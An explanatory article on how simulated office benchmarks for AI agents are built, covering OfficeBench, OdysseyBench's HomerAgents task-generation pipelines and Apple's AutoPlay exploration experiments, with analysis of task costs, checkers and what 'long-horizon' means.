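# Building long-horizon office benchmarks for AI agents: exploration, task generation and success criteria

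## What is a simulated office benchmark, and why let agents write its tasks?

A simulated office benchmark is a set of tasks that test AI agents in a stand-in for ordinary office software, with documents, spreadsheets, email and a calendar. An agent receives a request, such as arranging a meeting or filling in a spreadsheet, and carries it out in the software. A program then checks the resulting files and mailboxes to decide whether the agent succeeded. Researchers use such benchmarks to compare AI models on clerical work, and use tasks of the same kind to train them. People used to write most of these tasks, but since 2025 several groups have had agents do much of the writing. *OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and the University of Edinburgh, used agents to explore an office environment and write 302 new tasks for it.

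### The parts of a task

In this field, an agent is a language model working in a loop. The model reads the request, chooses an action, receives the result as text or a screenshot, and chooses again, until it declares the job finished or runs out of steps. Each such attempt is called a run. A surrounding program passes the model's actions to the software and returns the results, so a score measures the model and the program together, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

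A task for such an agent has four parts. The instruction states what the user wants. The starting state is everything in the software when the run begins, down to individual emails and spreadsheet rows. The allowed actions are the operations the software offers the agent, and the checker is the program that tests whether the conditions for success are met after the run.

How hard a task is, and whether it can be done at all, depends on the initial state as well as the instruction. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*, Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025) use the example of removing all of next Tuesday's events from a calendar. If the calendar has no events that Tuesday, there is nothing to do. They define a task as a goal paired with an initial state, in this case an application already filled with data. The checker matters because an agent's own report is poor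 evidence that it succeeded. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, where the test should be whether the reservation exists in the database.

To test the final state, a researcher needs software they can inspect and reset, which is difficult with live services. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of 108 desktop tasks, uses self-hosted copies of 31 web services because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and carry histories that nobody can reproduce. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an invented mailbox of 65 messages, 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. One function resets this environment and another takes a snapshot for the checker. Unlike a real mailbox, the simulated one records the agent's changes in a separate log but still reads messages from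 the original mailbox, so an agent that files a message and looks again to confirm may not see the change.

### OfficeBench

*OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first environments of this kind, and *OdysseyBench* later reworked its tasks. The environment runs in a Docker container, a sealed package of software that starts up the same way every time. Each email is an .eml file in its owner's folder, each user's calendar is a single .ics file, and other documents are in a data folder.

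Python code carries out the agent's actions, which consist of 23 operations across nine applications. Word has four operations (create, read, write, convert to PDF), Excel has five, and PDF, Calendar and Email have three each. Text recognition, ChatGPT and a command shell have one each. The ninth application, System, has one operation that moves the agent between applications (`switch_app`) and another that submits the finished work.

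At step *t* the agent may use only the operations of the application it is currently in, plus those two. It chooses based on the history *H<sub>t</sub>* = [(*A*<sub>1</sub>, *α*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>), …, (*A*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *α*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)], which lists the application, action and output for every earlier step. Restricting the available operations keeps prompts short. With GPT-4o, an average step used about 1,440 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with 2,178 when the prompt listed every operation. A run ends when the agent submits, when it repeats the same operation five times in a row, or after 50 steps.

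One of the simplest tasks is to add a meeting to Bob's calendar for 17 May 2024, from 10:30 to 11:00. The agent switches to the calendar, calls `create_event` with a user, a title, a start and an end, and finishes. The checker searches Bob's .ics file for the start and end times and the word "meeting"; for other tasks it compares files or runs a short piece of code. Some tasks take extra steps because the available operations are limited. For example, no operation edits a PDF, so an agent has to convert the file to Word, make the change there and convert it back.

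People wrote all 300 tasks, of which 93 need one application, 95 need two and 112 need three. For the two-application tasks, annotators went through every pair of applications and thought up realistic jobs for each pair. They then extended some of these jobs to make the three-application tasks. For example, one task was to read participants from a spreadsheet and put a training session in their calendars, and the extended version also required emailing each of them the details.

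Wang and colleagues then made up the files that each task needed, to avoid using private data. ChatGPT wrote the text and Python programs generated the numbers. For a table of exam results, ChatGPT listed common student names and a random generator gave each student a score between 0 and 100. They made PDFs and images by laying out a web page and converting it. The files look plausible at a glance but have no history behind them. Creating them after the tasks does have the advantage that if a task mentions an exam spreadsheet, someone creates one.

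### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

OfficeBench and later office benchmarks use the phrase "long-horizon planning". The phrase can refer to three quantities, and a task can be long by one of them and short by the others.

Some authors use "long-horizon" to mean that a task takes many actions. In the hardest tasks of *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an agent typically needs 40 to 60 steps. That count depends heavily on the interface. OfficeBench's `create_event` enters a whole appointment in one action, while an AgentSynth agent has to fill in the calendar's form with mouse clicks and keystrokes. In one of the hardest AgentSynth tasks, the agent has to find a college's graduation date, add a calendar entry with a note, and set a reminder for one day before, which would probably take a person a few minutes. Step counts also differ between papers for the same benchmark. *AgentSynth*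 puts the original OSWorld, a desktop benchmark from 2024, at 10 to 15 steps per task, while *OSWorld 2.0* puts it at about 30.

Others mean many hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it, however long the agent runs. METR also requires that the work can't simply be divided among many people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and searching ten million words of text for one detail doesn't count as a long task either. By this measure, office and desktop tasks have become much longer. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person about 1.6 hours, against roughly two minutes in the original, a factor of 48. The number of agent steps rose only about tenfold, from around 30 to an average of 318 tool calls. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*,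 by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at Baidu (2026), timed people on 100 office tasks and found a mean of 2.32 hours, with the longest at 8.35.

OdysseyBench is long in a different sense, because the facts needed for a task are scattered across a long history. The agent sees a general request and has to recover file names, times and values from at least five days of chat between a user and an assistant. Once it has them, most tasks take only 3 to 15 steps. The conversations behind the 302 new tasks average about 5,170 tokens, or roughly 4,000 English words, which a current model can read in a single pass. Zhou and colleagues object that office benchmarks of this type measure length by applications, action steps or dialogue when they should measure human labour. That is a fair objection to calling the tasks "long", but they still test whether an agent can find details in earlier conversations, which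 a count of hours can miss. Real requests do depend on such conversations, and METR acknowledges that its own self-contained tasks leave out that kind of context.

### What a human-written task costs

The main argument for having agents write the tasks is that writing them by hand takes people a lot of time. Xie and colleagues compiled the hours people spent on three benchmarks: τ-bench, in which agents serve retail and airline customers; the original OSWorld; and TheAgentCompany, a simulated company with office and programming jobs.

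| Benchmark | Basis of the estimate | Human hours per task | Labour cost per task at $2–25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 40 manual inspections at an assumed 3 minutes each | about 2 | $4–50 |
| OSWorld | 1,800 hours for 412 tasks | 4.4 | $8.80–110 |
| TheAgentCompany | 3,000 hours for 175 tasks | 17.1 | $34–425 |

The τ-bench figure is a lower bound because it excludes the design of the database and the interface. Generating a chain of six subtasks with AgentSynth costs about $0.60, for about 50 steps at roughly 1.1 cents each. Each added subtask produces another, longer task, so Xie and colleagues count six tasks per chain, at $0.10 each.

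That last step favors AgentSynth, because the six tasks are extensions of one another. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the OSWorld desktop, which AgentSynth reuses. OSWorld comes with evaluation scripts, while AgentSynth relies on an LLM judge, a language model that grades the run. Even counting one task per chain, the saving against OSWorld is between 15-fold and 180-fold, depending on the wage.

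Hours per finished task also leave out the work spent on discarded tasks. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,715 proposals from office workers. Experts kept 595 that described a real need and a clear deliverable, then narrowed those to 282 that were long enough and still feasible. The final benchmark has 100. The work also has to be repeated as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 already reaches 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. Training requires many more tasks. Ramrakhya and colleagues generated 30,000 for phone and desktop applications, which would have taken 132,000 hours at OSWorld's 4.4 hours per task, or about 66 years of full-time work.

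Taking tasks from an existing source avoids both the expense of writing them by hand and the need for agents to write them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses tasks from a nationally administered Office certification exam, with 7,118 criteria that a program can grade. But an exam has a limited number of questions, and they test proficiency with the software more than the ability to do a day's work.

The OSWorld 2.0 team tried using models to propose tasks but mostly abandoned the approach. The models produced proposals quickly, but the input files were unrealistic, the workflows were shallow sequences of unrelated operations, and the scoring could give an agent credit without it doing the job. The team kept the method as a source of ideas, and trained annotators produced about 90% of the final tasks.

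### Tasks written without looking

Much of the trouble comes from models writing about software they have not seen. A model's training covers what office work generally looks like, but not which files a particular environment contains or which operations its calendar supports. Ramrakhya and colleagues argue that a task generator, the model that writes the tasks, can get this information only by interacting with the environment. Without it, they say, the tasks are generic, with no guarantee that an agent can complete them.

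The graduation task from AgentSynth shows how easily this goes wrong. It includes setting a reminder for the day before, an ordinary request that the desktop calendar used in AgentSynth supports. OfficeBench's `create_event` has no field for a reminder, so the same request would be impossible there, and a reader couldn't tell that from its wording.

The instructions that Wang, Han and colleagues wrote for their task generator read like a record of such mistakes. Emails have no drafts or attachments. Calendar events have no reminders or locations, so a location has to go in the event's title. Agents cannot make PowerPoint files, or any text file except the one that holds the final answer. A list like this can keep the generator from relying on missing features, but finding out whether a salary spreadsheet exists, or who appears in its fifth row, requires opening the file.

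An impossible task can look like a hard one in the results, because every agent fails it. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task. A mismatch between a task and what the agent can access can also go unnoticed if the grader is lenient. After testing eight model configurations on EmailBench, Singh and colleagues found that 54 of its 206 scenarios involved tools the agents had not received or a user whose mailbox they did not have. Each of the eight configurations passed a larger share of those 54 than of the rest. The two groups also differ in other ways. For example, an LLM judge alone decides 42.6% of the 54, compared with 13.2% of the others.

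Several pipelines therefore have a model explore the environment before any task exists. In *OS-Helix* (2026), a system for training desktop agents, the model proposes an instruction only after observing the files and the application's state. HomerAgents, the system that generated OdysseyBench, assigns a separate explorer to each office application and passes what the explorers find to the task generator.

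## How did OdysseyBench turn an explored office environment into tasks?

HomerAgents has two pipelines. HomerAgents-Neo explores an office environment and writes new tasks about what it finds there. HomerAgents+ skips the exploration because it starts from the 300 tasks that people wrote for OfficeBench and adds conversations to them. Both pipelines hide the details of each task in several days of chat. In their code repository, Wang and colleagues describe OdysseyBench as a benchmark of "Agent Memory", and many of its design choices make more sense as ways to test memory than as ways to make office work harder.

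### The team of agents

HomerAgents-Neo runs on Magentic-One, a general system from Microsoft Research in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. The orchestrator keeps two written records (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-One*, 2024). Before any work starts, it fills in one of them, the task ledger, with the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and some educated guesses. It then writes a plan that assigns each step to a member of the team.

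The other record is a progress ledger. At every step, the orchestrator records whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next and what that agent should do. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once the counter exceeds a limit (two in the experiments), the orchestrator works out what went wrong, rewrites the plan and starts again. The plan is a guide that agents don't have to follow exactly.

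Fourney and colleagues built Magentic-One to solve tasks, such as answering a question that requires searching the web and reading a PDF. Wang and colleagues use the same machinery to write tasks, and call their explorers "surfers", apparently after Magentic-One's WebSurfer and FileSurfer. The FileSurfer opens documents in a read-only viewer.

HomerAgents-Neo has one explorer for each application, but Wang and colleagues do not list them. Four of these researchers also worked on a closely related system. *LEGOMem* (Han, Couturier and colleagues, 2025) ran OfficeBench on a Magentic-One-style team with one agent each for Word, Excel, Calendar, Email and System, and one for both PDFs and text recognition.

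This arrangement gives each model fewer options. The orchestrator chooses among half a dozen agents, and each agent chooses among a handful of operations, whereas a single agent would have to choose among every operation at once. Fourney and colleagues suggest that language models may find such a hierarchy easier to reason about. It also adds a step where information can be lost. In LEGOMem, an agent that finishes a subtask sends the orchestrator a summary. If the explorers in HomerAgents-Neo do the same, any detail an explorer omits never reaches the agent that writes the task.

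Every agent in HomerAgents uses GPT-4.1, which Wang and colleagues chose to balance ability and cost. The same model therefore reads the files, writes the task and its success criteria, and invents the conversation. If it misreads a spreadsheet, no other model can catch the error until the finished task goes through quality control.

### The four phases

The pipeline takes a set of applications, *A*, and an environment, ℰ, and works through four phases.

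| Phase | Agent | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Orchestrator | *A* and ℰ | Plan *P* = {*P*<sub>surf</sub>, *P*<sub>task</sub>, *P*<sub>dial</sub>} |
| Exploration | One explorer *S<sub>k</sub>* for each application *a<sub>k</sub>* | *P*<sub>surf</sub>, *a<sub>k</sub>* and ℰ | Context *C* |
| Task generation | Task generator | *P*<sub>task</sub> and *C* | Task *τ* = {*T*, *I*, *K*, *E*} |
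| Dialogue generation | Dialogue generator | *P*<sub>dial</sub>, *C*, *I* and *K* | Dialogue *D* |

The plan has one part for the explorers, one for the task generator and one for the dialogue generator. The context combines whatever the explorers bring back:

*C* = ⋃<sub>*k*</sub> *S<sub>k</sub>*(*P*<sub>surf</sub>, *a<sub>k</sub>*, ℰ)

Only the orchestrator and the explorers can access ℰ. The task generator opens no files, so all its information about this office comes from *C* and its instructions.

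The task description *T* states the full job, which consists of one to five subtasks. An agent with only *T* and the software should be able to complete the job. The tested agent instead sees the task intent *I*, which is a general request. The checker uses the success criteria *E*, which the tested agent doesn't see either.

*K* supplies the details that *I* leaves out and the files do not contain. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the corresponding field is called "ground truth memory". It lists facts and action items, such as the name of an output file, the time of a meeting or the words that an event title should contain. The task generator must keep the solution out of this list, including any value that the agent could read from a file or calculate. In the body of the paper, Wang and colleagues call *K* the "subtask instructions", which is misleading because it sounds like a procedure.

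Together, *I*, *K* and the files must therefore contain all the information that *T* requires. If *K* lacks the name of an output file, the tested agent cannot learn it and the task is impossible. If the name appears in *I*, the agent has less reason to read the chat.

In the prompts, *I* is called the "query sentence" because an agent can use it to search the chat for relevant passages. Wang and colleagues gave the agent the whole conversation in some experiments and only the messages or summaries that a search returned in others.

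In the last phase, the orchestrator divides *K* among five days, numbered 0 to 4, and passes the exact facts for each day to the dialogue generator. No fact may appear on two days. Small talk surrounds the facts, and if the facts run out early, the remaining days contain only small talk. The small talk must not include anything that looks like another task, because the tested agent might carry it out. Each message has a timestamp and a sender.

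When the user in these conversations mentions a job, the assistant says it will do it but never does any work, so the files stay unchanged. Wang and colleagues explain that this lets them write many conversations without running the software. It also leaves the whole task for the tested agent. If the assistant had updated a spreadsheet on day 1, the starting files would have to include that update, and the agent would have less to do.

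### A constructed example

This section uses an example to show how the parts fit together. The example starts from a real check in Wang and colleagues' rules for the task generator, and the rest is fictional. The check tests whether row 5, column 2 of `data/salary.xlsx` contains the value 200000.

Suppose the user is Bob and today is 1 May 2020. The orchestrator plans a task about pay, so it has the Excel explorer read the spreadsheets and the calendar explorer list Bob's events. OfficeBench prints a spreadsheet as a list of cell positions and values, counting from 1. The Excel explorer finds the name Dana at (5, 1) and the number 180000 at (5, 2), under the heading "Salary". The calendar explorer finds that Bob's only event on 6 May is a meeting from 9:00 to 10:00. The task generator writes the four components of the task from these reports, which make up *C*.

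| Component | Content | Does the tested agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, task description | Raise Dana's salary in `data/salary.xlsx` by 20,000. Add an event titled "Salary review Dana" to Bob's calendar on 6 May 2020, from 14:00 to 14:30. | No |
| *I*, task intent | Make the pay change we discussed and put the follow-up meeting in my calendar. | Yes |
| *K*, subtask instructions | Four facts about the raise and the meeting | Only through the chat |
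| *E*, success criteria | Cell (5, 2) of `data/salary.xlsx` contains 200000. Bob's calendar file contains the start time, the end time and the words "Salary", "review" and "Dana". | No |

The orchestrator then assigns the four facts in *K* to days.

| Day | Fact that the conversation must contain |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pay change is for Dana, and the figures are in `data/salary.xlsx`. |
| 1 | Dana's raise is 20,000 a year, and the new total should replace the old salary. |
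| 2 | The follow-up meeting is on 6 May 2020, from 14:00 to 14:30. |
| 3 | The calendar event should have the title "Salary review Dana". |
| 4 | None, only small talk |

On day 1, for instance, Bob might complain about the rain, mention that Dana is getting 20,000 more a year, and then ask for lunch ideas. The assistant promises to update the spreadsheet but doesn't, so it still shows 180000 when the test begins.

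The value 200000 appears in *E* but not in *T*, *I* or *K*. The task generator can work it out only because an explorer reported Dana's current salary. Without that report, the generator could still have written a believable task about a raise, but it would have had to guess the number in the check and the row to look in. The rule against putting solutions in *K* also matters, because if Bob mentioned the new total in the chat, the agent could copy it without looking up the old salary.

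A successful run takes six actions. The agent switches to Excel, reads the spreadsheet, writes 200000 in the cell, switches to the calendar, creates the event and submits its work. It can fail even if it uses the software correctly. An agent that misses the message on day 1 lacks the size of the raise, and one that treats 20,000 as the new salary enters the wrong number. An agent might also treat the assistant's promise as already kept and leave the spreadsheet unchanged.

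### What exploration means in practice

The prompts published with the paper suggest that HomerAgents' exploration is more modest than the "systematic environment exploration" Wang and colleagues describe. The orchestrator's first step, titled "FILE READING", begins with reading "some existing files", such as spreadsheets, emails and calendar entries. The orchestrator may ask the other agents to list and read files, but it must not create new items while preparing a task.

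These prompts don't require the agents to open every file, try every operation or track what they have covered. The orchestrator is told to look for information related to the task it will propose, which suggests that it may have chosen a task before it starts reading. It is also allowed to proceed when there are no files. In the paper's algorithm, every explorer contributes to *C*, but Magentic-One's orchestrator picks the next agent at each step, and no published instruction requires it to call them all.

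From reading, the agents learn what the environment contains but much less about what the software can do. Wang and colleagues supply most of that knowledge by hand, in the task generator's rules about missing features such as reminders. The orchestrator also receives sample task specifications and must copy the format of their success criteria.

This is a sensible division for OfficeBench's applications. They have only 23 operations, so a person can write down their limits in a page or two, whereas the contents of the files vary. Trying out operations would also change the files, and someone would have to restore them before the task could use them. But Wang and colleagues claim that the exploration phase grounds tasks in the applications' real capabilities, and in the prompts the handwritten rules provide most of that grounding. To use HomerAgents-Neo with different software, someone would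 first have to find its limits and write new rules.

The environment is probably small. Setting up Wang and colleagues' repository involves copying the starting files from OfficeBench, where Wang, Cui and colleagues gave each task its own folder of invented files. If the explorers work in those folders, they see only a few files made for one earlier task, far fewer than an office accumulates. That would also explain why the orchestrator's instructions allow for finding no files.

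The published prompts are limited evidence because they do not cover the whole system. Wang and colleagues print none for the explorers, whose instructions might require more thorough work. The prompts also differ from the algorithm. In the algorithm the task generator creates the task, but in the prompts the orchestrator proposes it and has the task generator write it down. The dialogue generator's prompt also refers to the task description, which is not among the generator's inputs in the algorithm. The prompts do support a narrower description of the exploration as reading existing material in order to write a task about it.

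### HomerAgents+

HomerAgents+ needs no explorers, because people have already written the task descriptions, and the files and success criteria exist too. It has to produce only an intent *I* and a dialogue *D* for each task. A generator writes them and a verifier criticises them, for at most five rounds. In round *i*:

{*I<sub>i</sub>*, *D<sub>i</sub>*} = *G*(*T*, *F*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

*F<sub>i</sub>* = *V*(*T*, *I<sub>i</sub>*, *D<sub>i</sub>*)

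*G* is the generator, *V* is the verifier and *F<sub>i</sub>* is the verifier's feedback, with *F*<sub>0</sub> empty. If the verifier approves the result, the loop stops. Otherwise the generator receives its last attempt and up to 300 characters of criticism, then tries again. After the fifth round, the loop returns the latest version even if the verifier has not approved it, so later checks have to catch any remaining faults.

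The generator splits the original task into subtasks, writes a summary of each day, and expands the summaries into a conversation of more than 100 messages over at least five days. Each subtask appears exactly once, with the last one in the user's final message. As in HomerAgents-Neo, the assistant only acknowledges the requests.

The verifier checks the number of days and messages, that the assistant speaks only after the user, that the conversation keeps every time, number, file name and application name from the original task, and that the small talk adds no extra work. Its requirements don't cover the intent, *I*, where a leftover detail would spare the agent from looking for it in the dialogue. Wang and colleagues look for such leaks at a later stage. The printed verifier prompt has a place for the conversation but none for *T*, which the verifier would need to detect a missing detail.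 The algorithm does pass *T* to the verifier, so the printed prompt is probably incomplete.

For the OfficeBench task of adding a meeting to Bob's calendar, HomerAgents+ could ask the agent only to add the meeting that Bob mentioned, and leave the date and times in the chat. The agent would have more to read and remember, but the same work to do in the software. Because the files and success criteria stay the same, researchers can run one model on both versions of a task and measure the effect of hiding the details.

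### The two halves of the benchmark

Wang and colleagues call the rewritten OfficeBench tasks OdysseyBench+ and the new ones OdysseyBench-Neo. Together they contain 602 tasks.

| | OdysseyBench+ | OdysseyBench-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 302 |
| Tasks with one application | 93 | 60 |
| Tasks with two applications | 95 | 71 |
| Tasks with three applications | 112 | 171 |
| Author of the task descriptions | People | GPT-4.1 |
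| Average chat sessions per task | 27.9 | 5.0 |
| Average messages per session | 11.4 | 73.2 |
| Average tokens per message | 10.9 | 14.0 |
| Average tokens of dialogue per task | 3,469 | 5,170 |

Of the Neo tasks, 57% need three applications, compared with 37% in OdysseyBench+. Comparing overall scores on the two halves therefore mixes the effect of the generation method with the effect of using more applications. The Neo dialogues are also 49% longer. They contain only about 15% more messages (roughly 366 against 318), so most of the difference comes from longer messages, which average about ten words each.

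Neither set of conversations matches its instructions closely. For Neo, Wang and colleagues asked for 100 to 120 messages a day and got an average of 73. For OdysseyBench+, they asked for about 100 to 120 messages in total and got nearly three times as many. They define a session as all the dialogue on one day, which would mean that an average OdysseyBench+ conversation covers 28 days, but the generator's outline has only about five. They attribute the many short sessions to OfficeBench's original conversation structure. However, OfficeBench tasks consist of an instruction and a set of files, with no conversations, so the source of this structure is unclear.

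How much text the tested agent reads also depends on how the researchers present the dialogue. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full history, they counted about 8,000 tokens for OdysseyBench+ and 6,700 for Neo, which reverses the order in the table, and they do not explain why. On either count, most of the text is irrelevant to the task. In a Neo task like the one about Dana's salary, the facts the agent needs could fit in four of the roughly 366 messages.

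## What does exploring the applications first add?

Exploring the applications first makes it more likely that an agent can complete the generated tasks. In the most direct test so far, it also made the tasks better training material, but only when the task generator had guidelines about which kinds of task to write. The test comes from AutoPlay, an Apple pipeline that Ramrakhya and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

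### From one exploration to many tasks

AutoPlay's explorer works from screenshots and taps, types and scrolls through an application. Its only instruction is to explore the application exhaustively and access all its features and stored data. GPT-4o plans each action, and a smaller model finds where on the screen to perform it. GPT-4o then compares the screens before and after the action and notes whether it worked.

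After each exploration run, GPT-4o condenses the screenshots into an ordered list of the actions taken and pages visited, and a list of the data found there. The explorer reads these summaries before its next run in the same application so that it can look for something new. The full screenshots of earlier runs would be too much for the model to take in. Each phone application gets three runs and each desktop application gets five. The memory isn't shared between applications, so what the explorer learns in the calendar isn't available when it moves on to the contacts.

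The task generator then receives the screenshots and actions from one run and one guideline prompt. Ramrakhya and colleagues wrote four of these prompts for phones. AutoPlay's tasks for a calendar application include examples that fit each prompt.

| Guideline | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature use | Use one function | Create an event called "Weekly Review" that repeats every seven days |
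| Composition | Combine several functions | Schedule a reminder for a dentist appointment and change the widget colour to cyan |
| Information retrieval | Answer a question from stored data | List the events from 20 to 25 October |
| Repetition | Apply one function to several items | Delete all events named "Review" |

The exploration run doesn't have to contain a solution to any of these tasks. If the explorer scrolled past events named "Review", the generator can write a task about deleting them, even though the explorer deleted nothing. Under the guidelines, a task can involve editing or deleting an existing item only if that item appears in the screenshots. Otherwise, the task must include creating the item first.

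One exploration run can support many tasks. The generator writes up to 50 tasks for each pairing of a run with a guideline, or up to 600 per phone application. Many are templates with interchangeable names and dates, which probably explains how 60 exploration runs on 20 applications led to about 20,000 tasks. Attempting every task once takes about 20,000 more runs, so the 60 exploration runs add very little to the total.

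### The test on 5,000 tasks per method

To measure the value of exploration, Ramrakhya and colleagues generated 5,000 Android tasks with each of four methods. The same GPT-4o-based executor attempted all the tasks, and GPT-4o also judged the runs. They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on each method's successful runs and tested the trained models on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that uses the same phone applications and has checkers with access to their internal state.

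| Task generator | Tasks the executor completed | AndroidWorld pass rate after training | AndroidWorld tasks solved at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 21.3% | 28.8% | 49.2% |
| Step-by-step chaining | 56.4% | 21.6% | 33.6% |
| AutoPlay without guidelines | 43.5% | 26.7% | 38.9% |
| AutoPlay | 46.0% | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Before this training, the model's pass rate was 19.5%.

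Even in the "no exploration" condition, the generator had detailed descriptions of the software's features, which Ramrakhya and colleagues wrote after exploring every application by hand. The calendar description covers reminders, repeating events, importing, printing and colour settings, but doesn't list any of the calendar's events. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of seeing an application's data more than the benefit of discovering its functions.

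The failures fit this interpretation. Without exploration, the generator often invented details. Its tasks did particularly badly compared with AutoPlay's when they involved deleting, editing or looking up existing data. A request to create a new note is safer because the note doesn't have to exist beforehand.

Having more successful runs to train on may explain some of AutoPlay's 9.4-point lead in the AndroidWorld pass rate, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. At the completion rates in the table, AutoPlay supplied about 2,300 successful runs, and the generator without exploration supplied about 1,065. But AutoPlay without guidelines supplied about 2,175, and the agent trained on them did no better than the agent trained on runs from the generator without exploration. Using all 20,000 AutoPlay tasks instead of 5,000 raised the pass rate only from 38.2% to 40.1%, which is within the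 reported margin of error.

The generator without exploration did have guidelines, in the same style as AutoPlay's. The agent trained with guidelines alone had a pass rate of about 29%, compared with about 27% for exploration alone and 38% for the two together. The guidelines seem to matter most for variety. The agent trained with guidelines but no exploration solved 49.2% of the benchmark's tasks at least once in five runs, while the one trained with exploration but no guidelines solved 38.9%.

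### Why the most completed tasks trained the worst agent

Step-by-step chaining, which Ramrakhya and colleagues adapted from AgentSynth, also involves interacting with the software. A model proposes a small subtask based on the current screen, and the executor attempts it in at most seven steps. The next subtask starts wherever that attempt ended. Afterwards, a model summarises the chain as one long task.

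A high completion rate is unsurprising, because the executor has already attempted each part of such a task before the task is written, and the model writing the summary has the results. The method also requires each subtask to be short, and because each one starts where the last stopped, the chain tends to stay in one part of the application. Ramrakhya and colleagues conclude that the tasks were easier and less varied than AutoPlay's. Training on them raised the model's pass rate by only 2.1 points.

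The poor result could also come from flawed examples. The training set for chaining included every run in which at least half of the subtasks succeeded, so some examples include failed subtasks. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these failures from the effect of easy tasks.

Ramrakhya and colleagues present AutoPlay's higher completion rate, compared with no exploration, as evidence that more of its tasks are feasible. But completion by an executor depends on ease as well as feasibility. If the judge makes no mistakes, the relationship is:

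completion rate = (share of tasks that are possible) × (share of possible tasks that the executor completes)

A 46% completion rate could mean that 90% of the tasks are possible and the executor completes 51% of those, or that 60% are possible and it completes 77%. If the generator produced only tasks that involved opening the calendar, the rate would be close to 100%.

The differences in completion rate therefore need separate explanations. Tasks written without exploration often referred to things that didn't exist, so AutoPlay's completion rate was probably higher because more of its tasks were possible. Chaining's rate was probably higher than AutoPlay's because its tasks were easier. A stronger executor would complete more of the possible tasks, which would bring the completion rate closer to the share of tasks that are possible. GPT-4o was a weak executor by the standards of 2026, so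 the experiment would be worth repeating with a current model.

The completion rate also depends heavily on the judge. In a separate experiment, Ramrakhya and colleagues had two models judge the same runs on the full set of about 20,000 phone tasks. GPT-4o accepted about 8,000 and Qwen2.5-VL 72B about 12,000, which would mean a completion rate of 40% or 60%. That difference is about twice the gap between AutoPlay and chaining. The same judge scored all four methods in the main comparison, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

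### What carries over to office benchmarks

AutoPlay produces training data, so developers can drop the runs where an executor fails and lose only some computing time. Ramrakhya and colleagues did this by training only on successful runs. Benchmark builders can't drop every task that an executor fails, because they would lose the hard tasks along with the impossible ones. They therefore have more to gain from using exploration to make tasks feasible, and they can learn less from a completion rate.

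The comparison also used only phone applications. On the desktop, training with AutoPlay's tasks raised the 7B model's score on OSWorld from 3.7% to 11.4%. This shows that the desktop tasks were useful, but they were not compared with desktop tasks generated without exploration.

Office work often involves moving information between applications, but Ramrakhya and colleagues report that AutoPlay struggled to generate desktop tasks that cross applications. Their count nevertheless places 1,589 of about 10,100 desktop tasks under "Multi Apps", and they don't explain the discrepancy. They attribute the weakness to a lack of variety in the desktop guidelines, and the guidelines support this explanation. One guideline lists operations such as adding items to a shopping cart and filling in a zip code, which suit an online shop better than an office.

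The explorer's separate memory for each application may also have contributed, since no single exploration connects an email to the spreadsheet it mentions. HomerAgents avoids this by passing all its explorers' findings to one task generator.

Wang and colleagues don't report a comparable test for OdysseyBench. Their main experiments vary the tested model and how it receives the conversation, but none removes the explorers. Comparing the benchmark's two halves wouldn't isolate the explorers' effect, because the halves also differ in other ways.

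A fairly simple direct test would be to run HomerAgents-Neo with an empty context *C*, keep the handwritten rules about missing features, and count the tasks that refer to files or values that don't exist. Judging by AutoPlay's results, these errors would be most common in tasks about existing spreadsheets and emails, and rare in tasks that create a new document.

### Other ways to look first

The explorer in *OS-Helix* has only four commands: open, click, scroll and done. It can't type, because typing could alter the files. A click can still delete an email, so the explorer's instructions also forbid it to change files or settings, submit forms or send messages. AutoPlay's explorer has more freedom to type and make changes, because each task begins from the state before the exploration run.

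*OS-Helix* also gives its explorer information in advance, including the exact file paths, a tutorial for the application and a screenshot. The explorer looks further only if it needs to know more about the interface. It also receives a record of the functions that earlier tasks in the same application have covered, with instructions to prefer neglected functions and avoid repeating an old task with a new file name. This record directly affects which task is chosen, whereas AutoPlay's memory affects only where the explorer goes next.

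Unlike HomerAgents, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lets the task generator explore the applications itself. The team built six simulated web applications, including email and a calendar, to train browser agents at Microsoft. While writing a task, the generator can query the application's database and browse its live interface.

Database access makes some facts much easier to find. One query could count a colleague's unanswered messages or find every pair of overlapping meetings, while an explorer might have to open dozens of screens. Exploring the interface is still necessary, because a database can contain values that no page displays or lets a user change.

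For live websites, whose databases they can't access, Awadallah and colleagues have a model explore each site once and store a summary of its content, features and structure. The task generator works from this summary, which avoids repeated visits, but the summary can go out of date when the site changes. A program tracks how the tasks are distributed by complexity, phrasing and other properties, to keep the collection varied.

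Neither project measures what its exploration contributes. The main ablations in *OS-Helix* vary the training data and training method but not the exploration. Awadallah and colleagues' 9B model reached 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites, compared with 34.1% for its predecessor. However, they also changed the underlying model, the agent that demonstrates the tasks, the judges and the environments.

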